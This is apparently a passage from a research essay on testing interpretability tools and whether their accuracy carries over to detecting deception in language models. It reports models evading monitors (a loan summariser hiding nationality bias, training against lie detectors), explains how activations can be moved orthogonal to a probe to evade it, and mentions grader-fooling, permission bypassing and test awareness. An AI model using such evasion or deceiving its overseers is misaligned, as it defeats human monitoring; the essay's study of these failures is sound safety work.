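The average cosine similarity was 0.465. A standard approximation gives about 0.24 for 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space. Yet the SAE reconstructed the layer's output with a normalised error of only 0.038, so it was using largely the wrong directions. The similarity stayed between 0.365 and 0.469 when the number of active features or the type of SAE was changed.

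A transcoder did better, at 0.709. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Korznikov and colleagues argue that imitating a computation limits the possible features more than reconstructing its result. This is plausible, but the transcoder also had nearly the same design as the neurons it was imitating. It kept its lead when they varied the details of its design, though every version still let only a few features be active. The lead could be smaller on an ordinary language model, whose neurons don't work this way.

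Researchers know which of the model's units are active but still have to guess what they mean. Automatic explanations scored 0.866 for its neurons, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary model of similar quality. Random guessing would score 0.5. The neurons that Korznikov and colleagues inspected by hand respond to things such as loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

They also trained 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. Each ordinary neuron was associated mainly with about 150 sparse neurons. One combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". This copy could provide a harder test because its neurons mix unrelated features, as neurons in ordinary language models often seem to. Researchers also know roughly which features each neuron mixes.

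### Do SAE benchmarks measure the right thing?

Researchers can't compare an SAE's directions with the true ones in ordinary language models, so they rely on benchmarks. Chanin tested whether the scores in SAEBench, the standard suite, track how many true features an SAE has recovered. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and added a perfect SAE that contained 4,096 of those features.

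One of the two unreliable benchmarks, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, which removes ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the score correlated at −0.64 with true recovery, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

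The other, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, leaves related categories intact. At its standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true recovery. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features can predict a property, correlated much better, at 0.48 to 0.87. But nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on the simplest version of that test, even though their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

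Chanin also measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. In one version of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably separate them. For a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, the required difference was at most 0.008. This was the most reliable benchmark in the audit, but it still had difficulty separating variants of one SAE design.

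Automatic explanation scores were also fairly stable, but Chanin couldn't check them against the artificial features, which have no meaning in ordinary language. Stability alone is weak evidence that the scores are valid, since random networks can score well too.

### How researchers plant a trait

Model organisms are closer to the problems that matter for safety. Researchers usually make one by further training a finished language model on examples of a chosen trait. These can be conversations that show the trait or invented documents, such as news articles, that mention it as an established fact. Researchers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the trait.

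This extra training can make the trait unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms and looked at what the training had changed on unrelated text. They ran each model before and after the training on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five positions:

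trace = average of (activations after training − activations before)

They then added this trace to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained to express a love of cats, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. With the results but no prompts, the figure was 82%. The best agent without the results reached 39%, even with 50 prompts.

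Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. This made predictions worse on the training documents in all three models, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Adding unrelated text to the training made the traces much weaker, but in one small Llama model it also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to plant. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

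A tool can therefore do well on a model organism by detecting what the model was recently trained on. That would be much less useful for a trait that arose during ordinary training, because no set of documents on a single subject produced it.

### The same trait, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often when triggered, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference version.

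Besides the usual methods, they worked examples of the quirk into the original preference training of one model, OLMo, whose data is public. They also used distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk. One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are its average success rates at identifying the quirk:

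| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Across all the distilled models, the average was 16.3%. If the oracle wrongly reported a quirk 5% of the time (an invented figure), its likelihood ratio would be about 8 on the directly trained models but about 3 on the distilled ones. A researcher who tested only one kind of model organism could badly misjudge how strongly a report from the oracle supports the presence of a quirk.

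The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the language model. Mixing in unrelated data wasn't a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had little effect, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the differences, though Szablewski and colleagues checked this for only one quirk. They also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because the SAEs gave so little usable signal. In an earlier study, teams had used SAEs, among other methods, to uncover a hidden objective.

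The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks had nothing to do with safety, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. A distilled model isn't more realistic just because its quirk is harder to find. Traits that arise naturally might be easier or harder to read than any of these, and nobody has a set of natural cases with known answers for comparison.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check whether the model reliably shows the planted trait, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise resembles a naturally trained model. According to its comparison of earlier work, two well-known studies, on hidden objectives and on "sleeper agents", measured how reliably the model showed the trait but not how natural its activations were.

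### Measuring the answer by sampling

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called CHIVE to look for odd behaviour in ordinary language models, with nothing planted in them. CHIVE then tests the possible causes by editing the prompt.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's output was 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

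Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was no more than 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents 1,294 such claims about Gemma, along with the original conversation. Some agents could also use one of three tools to read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, or the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that turns activations into sentences.

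The table shows each agent's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

| Agent | Conversation only | With oracle | With sentences | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The results were similar for a second language model and when agents could use the tools more often. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

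The agents did take the tools into account. The sentence tool made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, which roughly cancelled out. In one case where the tool misled the agent, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, although the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's sentences described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

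The sentences usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. An AI judge found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims.

CHIVE may be a hard test for these tools because the cause to be found is in the prompt, which an agent without tools can also read. Model organisms have the opposite bias, since the planted trait comes from training and is often absent from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a successful strategy on such models is to look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the text.

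They accept several other limits. Anyone who can run the model can find the answer by making the edit, so predicting it isn't useful in itself. Agents weren't allowed to change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what it means for Anthropic's published reports on its models. Those reports often cover behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, that is more complex than a coding mistake and may have clearer internal representations. They also tend to describe what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour. But a report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend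 treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one.

Karvonen and colleagues used the four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published to test whether a tool that can't confirm a cause might still suggest one that nobody had considered. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Each model's first three guesses included the cause the tool had found at least 60% of the time. The descriptions might have contained hints, since they came from people who knew the answers, but the results suggest that these particular discoveries didn't require access to the activations.

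### How these tests compare with scientific models

| Source of the answer | Realism of the network | Certainty of the answer | Closeness to deception or hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the network | Low, though the Sparse Transformer learned from real text | Very high for the network's parts, lower for their meanings | Remote |
| Planted by training | An ordinary language model with unusual extra training | High for the trait, low for how the network represents it | Potentially very close |
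| Measured by sampling | An ordinary language model, mostly with real users' prompts | High for the effect of an edit, low for what happens inside | Mostly remote so far |
| Science | Ordinary training, but on scientific data | Often high for the fact, lower for whether the network uses it | Remote |

Scientific models have one clear advantage over model organisms because nobody trained them to contain the answer. When a DNA model's activations match the evolutionary tree, the match can't come from a few thousand documents written to plant it. Evo 2's classification labels are a partial exception. But researchers who plant a trait in a model organism at least know that the model shows it.

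The main comparison of tools used everyday prompts, but future sampling could focus more on safety. CHIVE has already run without modification on simulated conversations designed to test for misaligned behaviour.

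## Whether a tool calibrated on science can be trusted on deception

Suppose a probe does well on every test with a DNA model. It places held-out groups of species correctly on the evolutionary tree, beats k-mer counts and detects no tree in networks that never learned it. A researcher then trains the same kind of probe on a language model, and it classifies the model as deceiving a user. The DNA results support that classification only if the probe's error rates stay roughly the same when the network, the data and the concept all change.

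### The dispute over gravitational waves

Physicists argued about a similar inference in the 1970s. In 1969, Joseph Weber had announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, with crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. Weber reported about seven peaks a day (Feiten, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*). That was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory, and six other experiments found nothing (Franklin, 2010, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*).

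To know whether a gravitational-wave detector works, you need to know whether it gives the right answer. But the right answer depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and finding that out takes a working detector. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress, and anyone checking a deception detector faces it too.

Calibration seemed to offer a way to settle the dispute. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bar detectors, which picked them up. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, whether he or the critics used it.

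Collins objected that a pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, so calibrating with it assumes what he called "near identity of effect" between the two. An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One researcher worried enough about this difference to try calibrating with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the pulses as a substitute. In his view, calibration settled the argument by limiting the interpretations people would consider, rather than by independently proving which detectors worked.

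Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that physicists had good reasons to side with the critics. The pulses did separate the two methods of analysis, and they weren't the only evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perovic, notes that Weber admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and that he had reported coincidences in data the detectors had recorded four hours apart. Collins says he never called the critics irrational, so he and Franklin may disagree less about the verdict than about what calibration contributed to it.

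Weber also proposed specific, testable ways in which real waves might differ from the pulses. He suggested that the waves lasted longer than expected, which would favour his method. His critics applied his method to their own data and still found nothing, and Ronald Drever, who ran one of the other experiments, had looked for long pulses without success.

Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release. For two months, Drever's group sent its bar pulses too weak to detect, and none became detectable. The group also sent in five equal, consecutive pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it up and looked larger than the last, but the group found no significant difference.

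Interpretability researchers could do the same by naming each difference between the evolutionary tree and deception and testing whether it changes a tool's error rates. However, the physicists could work out how good a substitute the pulse was because they had a theory of what a gravitational wave should do to a metal bar. Nobody has a comparable theory of what deception should do to a network's activations. Deception is much more like the Weber case, which Franklin calls atypical in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* because the substitute is clearly adequate in most physics experiments.

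### Thermometers without a standard

The philosopher Nora Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that calibration needn't be circular, because physicists can start from tentative assumptions and correct them when results conflict. Boyd cites Hasok Chang for this idea. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, reaches a related conclusion about the collider, whose calibration and measurements are closely intertwined.

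Chang's main example is the thermometer. Early makers assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms, but checking this seemed to require a thermometer that already worked. They started from the human sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquids expand when heated. They then marked a scale using events that seemed to happen at a constant temperature, such as water boiling. The resulting thermometers could correct the senses and show that the boiling point wasn't quite constant.

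In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without a standard, on the principle that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This was a good reason not to rely on mercury for precise work at those temperatures, though it didn't prove that the air thermometers were right.

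Researchers could train several deception probes on different sets of examples and run them all on the same new conversations. If the probes disagree about a conversation, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since they might all respond to the same irrelevant feature.

Boiling water gives thermometers a known reference point, and the closest equivalent for deception is a model that writes down a plan to mislead someone and then carries it out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that such cases are usually easy to label. But a probe that does well on them might be detecting the written plan, and we most need a probe when the plan is unwritten. Similarly, a mercury thermometer calibrated in boiling water can't measure the temperature of a furnace hot enough to boil mercury.

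### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to "cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". Whether a statement counts as strategic deception therefore depends on what the model believes and intends, and both are often unclear from a transcript.

They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, is clearly strategic deception, because it depends on what the opponent will believe.

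A language model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to hide information or just a habit that training reinforced, and Smith and colleagues say further investigation is needed to tell which.

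Role-play also makes deception hard to label. In a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, and described its character snapping to attention. MASK would label this response dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt. But the response reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, one of its most common answers was an AI safety researcher.

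A prompt may also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case "I'm Qwen" wasn't a lie. With the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always got it to stop. Two prompts that give a model a false identity may therefore need different labels.

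Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. One is to look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Even if they plant a belief through further training, they have to check that the model holds it. Studying agents that take actions is more promising, because researchers can observe an agent doing something that contradicts what it said.

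Even perfect labels might not correspond to any one thing inside the network. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. But it may have no variable for them, because its search for good moves keeps finding them anyway. Deception could arise in a similar way. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) recommends studying the simpler abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the world and the user.

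Researchers often can't agree on whether a given case counts as deception. Biologists also disagree about parts of the evolutionary tree, but they agree on what a correct tree would describe.

### Models that evade the tool

Evo 2's training did not reward it for hiding the tree. But developers might train a language model against a deception probe, either deliberately or by repeatedly choosing the versions that trigger it least. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave, which found that training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

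A simple probe shows why evasion is possible. If **x** is the list of activations and **w** is the probe's list of weights, then:

probe score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

Changing the activations **x** at right angles to the probe's weights **w** leaves the score unchanged. With 4,096 activations, there are 4,095 independent directions like this, and a network could carry the same information in them. If training penalises a high score, the model can lower the penalty by deceiving less or by moving the information into those directions. If it moves the information, the probe's sensitivity would be lower than the value measured before training.

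Researchers could test this difference by training a DNA model further, with a penalty whenever a probe recovers the evolutionary tree, and then using altered sequences to check whether the model's predictions still depend on evolutionary relationships. If the predictions still depended on them but the probe's score had fallen, the probe would be easy to evade even when the right answer is known.

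A language model may also recognise a test and behave honestly during it. Researchers would then have no examples of the deception they care about most, so they couldn't measure how often a tool misses it. Interpretability tools may help with this. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) discussed Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, where simple changes to the activations worked better than more complex methods. The talk also argued that the proxy tasks Nanda's team favours have to connect to concrete safety goals. By that standard, predicting bacterial DNA is a rather distant substitute.

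### What a report is worth when deception is rare

Suppose the error rates do carry over exactly. The invented tool described earlier has a sensitivity of 73% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If 1% of 10,000 conversations involve deception, the tool flags 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 73 of the 2,053 flagged conversations, or 3.6%, are deceptive.

If *p* is the share of conversations that involve deception, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the false-positive rate, then:

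chance of deception after a positive report = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

The next table shows what happens if the error rates change, with *p* still at 1%.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Chance of deception after a positive report |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 73% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 73% | 5% | 13% |
| 73% | 1% | 42% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5% |

Raising the sensitivity from 73% to 95% barely helps, because most flagged conversations are still honest. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.74% for a flagged conversation to be as likely deceptive as honest. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take about 400 honest conversations with no false alarms. These would need to include difficult cases, such as fiction, role-play and honest mistakes.

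Fortunately, researchers can put an upper limit on the false-positive rate in ordinary use without labelling anything. If a tool flags 0.5% of all conversations, and deception really is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.5%. The sensitivity is harder to find, and it then matters a great deal. If *s* is the share of conversations that the tool flags, the formula becomes:

chance of deception after a positive report = *pa* / *s*

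With *p* at 1% and *s* at 0.5%, a sensitivity of 30% gives a 60% chance that a flagged conversation is deceptive, while a sensitivity of 3% gives only 6%. Tests on scientific models would be most valuable if they helped us estimate sensitivity, but it is also the number that evasion and test recognition are most likely to change.

A tool with high error rates can still be useful as a first filter. Someone who read only the 2,053 flagged conversations, about a fifth of the total, would find 73 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second tool had the same error rates and made mistakes unrelated to the first tool's, a flag from both would raise the chance that a conversation is deceptive to 12%.

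These calculations work less well for a hidden goal, because a model either has one or doesn't. The 1% is then someone's judgement about that model, since there is no large set of similar cases to estimate it from.

### What is likely to carry over

Many of the failures found on scientific models come from the tools' mathematics. A plain gradient is zero once an output reaches its cap, whether the output stands for a molecular fragment or a lie. An SAE can rebuild activations accurately from the wrong directions, whatever the activations represent. Geneformer and ESM-2 are transformers, like most language models, and Evo 2 uses attention in some of its layers. A tool's failure on these networks is therefore a good reason to check for the same failure on a language model.

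A tool's success depends largely on the concept it is used to find. Relationships between species affect DNA throughout a genome, so a researcher can reduce noise by averaging a model's activations over dozens of stretches. A lie may occupy only a few words of one conversation, so the researcher can't reduce noise in the same way.

Even moving from truth to deception within one language model is risky. Tiwari and colleagues ran their experiment on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. On 800 statements, removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True. Accuracy didn't improve from its original 40%. The features clearly affected the answers, but removing them made the model more likely to answer "False" without making it more honest.

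Failing a scientific test is usually stronger evidence than passing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for quarks, which have a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo built an apparatus to look for such charges, and at first it measured a continuous range of values. Decades of experiments had found only whole multiples of the electron's charge, so the result counted against the apparatus. After Morpurgo moved its plates further apart, it measured only whole multiples. Passing this check didn't show that the apparatus would detect a quark, but until then there was no reason to trust it.

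Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of working on deception. Suppose also that 90% of tools that work on deception would pass a scientific test, as would 60% of tools that don't. With these invented figures, a pass raises the chance that the tool works on deception from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

Failing a scientific test is strong evidence against a tool only if the test is easier than detecting deception. If a tool had a 50% chance of being good, and the test was so hard that only 30% of good tools and 5% of bad ones passed, a pass would raise that chance to 86% and a failure would lower it only to 42%. A failure also counts against the tool only if separate evidence shows that the network uses the scientific fact the tool was meant to find.

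Scientific tests may be more informative about the simpler abilities that Angelou and Smith list. Strategic deception requires some model of what another agent believes or will do, and Ehrlich and colleagues could read and change a network's beliefs about each of two simulated agents. A tool that failed on that network would be a poor choice for finding a language model's beliefs about its user. Success wouldn't show that the tool can detect deception, because honest activities such as teaching also require knowing what someone else believes.

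### Testing whether the rankings agree

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial would take too long. A trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure, for example, instead of waiting for heart attacks. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint. Johansson (2026) calls a surrogate good if the result of an experiment that uses it predicts the result that the real outcome would have given. A tool's score on scientific models could be tested in the same way, with its score on planted traits as the outcome:

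1. Choose at least 20 tools and fix their settings.
2. Measure each tool's sensitivity and false-positive rate on several scientific models, using facts that behavioural tests show the models use.
3. Do the same on language models with planted traits, including deceptive ones, and on matching models without them.
4. Rank the tools in each domain and correlate the rankings.

Tiwari and colleagues cite a finding from SAEBench that improvements on its proxy measures don't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Szablewski and colleagues found that the rankings of training methods shift. Together, these findings suggest that rankings may not be very stable even within language models.

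Unstable rankings within each domain would limit the correlation between domains. Suppose the tools' rankings on two scientific models correlate at 0.6, and their rankings on two planted traits correlate at 0.5. Even if the same underlying quality determined success in both domains, the expected correlation between rankings on one scientific model and one planted trait would be only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be close to that limit. Averaging over more models and traits would raise the limit.

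Testing only a few tools also makes the correlation imprecise. With 20 tools, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. The real uncertainty would be larger if many of the tools were variants of one design, because they wouldn't be independent observations.

The experiment should also include an ordinary language task, such as predicting whether a film review is favourable. If rankings on film reviews predicted success on planted traits as well as rankings on DNA did, scientific models would add little to this part of calibration.

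Researchers couldn't use a DNA model to calibrate today's activation oracles and tools that turn activations into sentences, because the model can't describe its activations in words. Probes and SAEs are easier to compare across DNA models and language models because researchers can train them on either.

A high correlation would help researchers choose between tools, but it wouldn't give them an error rate for deception. For example, the best tool in both domains might have a false-positive rate of 2% on DNA and 20% on conversations. Medical surrogates have a similar problem, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) criticises existing methods for neglecting differences between the patients in different trials. Planted traits are also a substitute for deception that arises on its own, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison if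 they ever had enough well-established natural cases.
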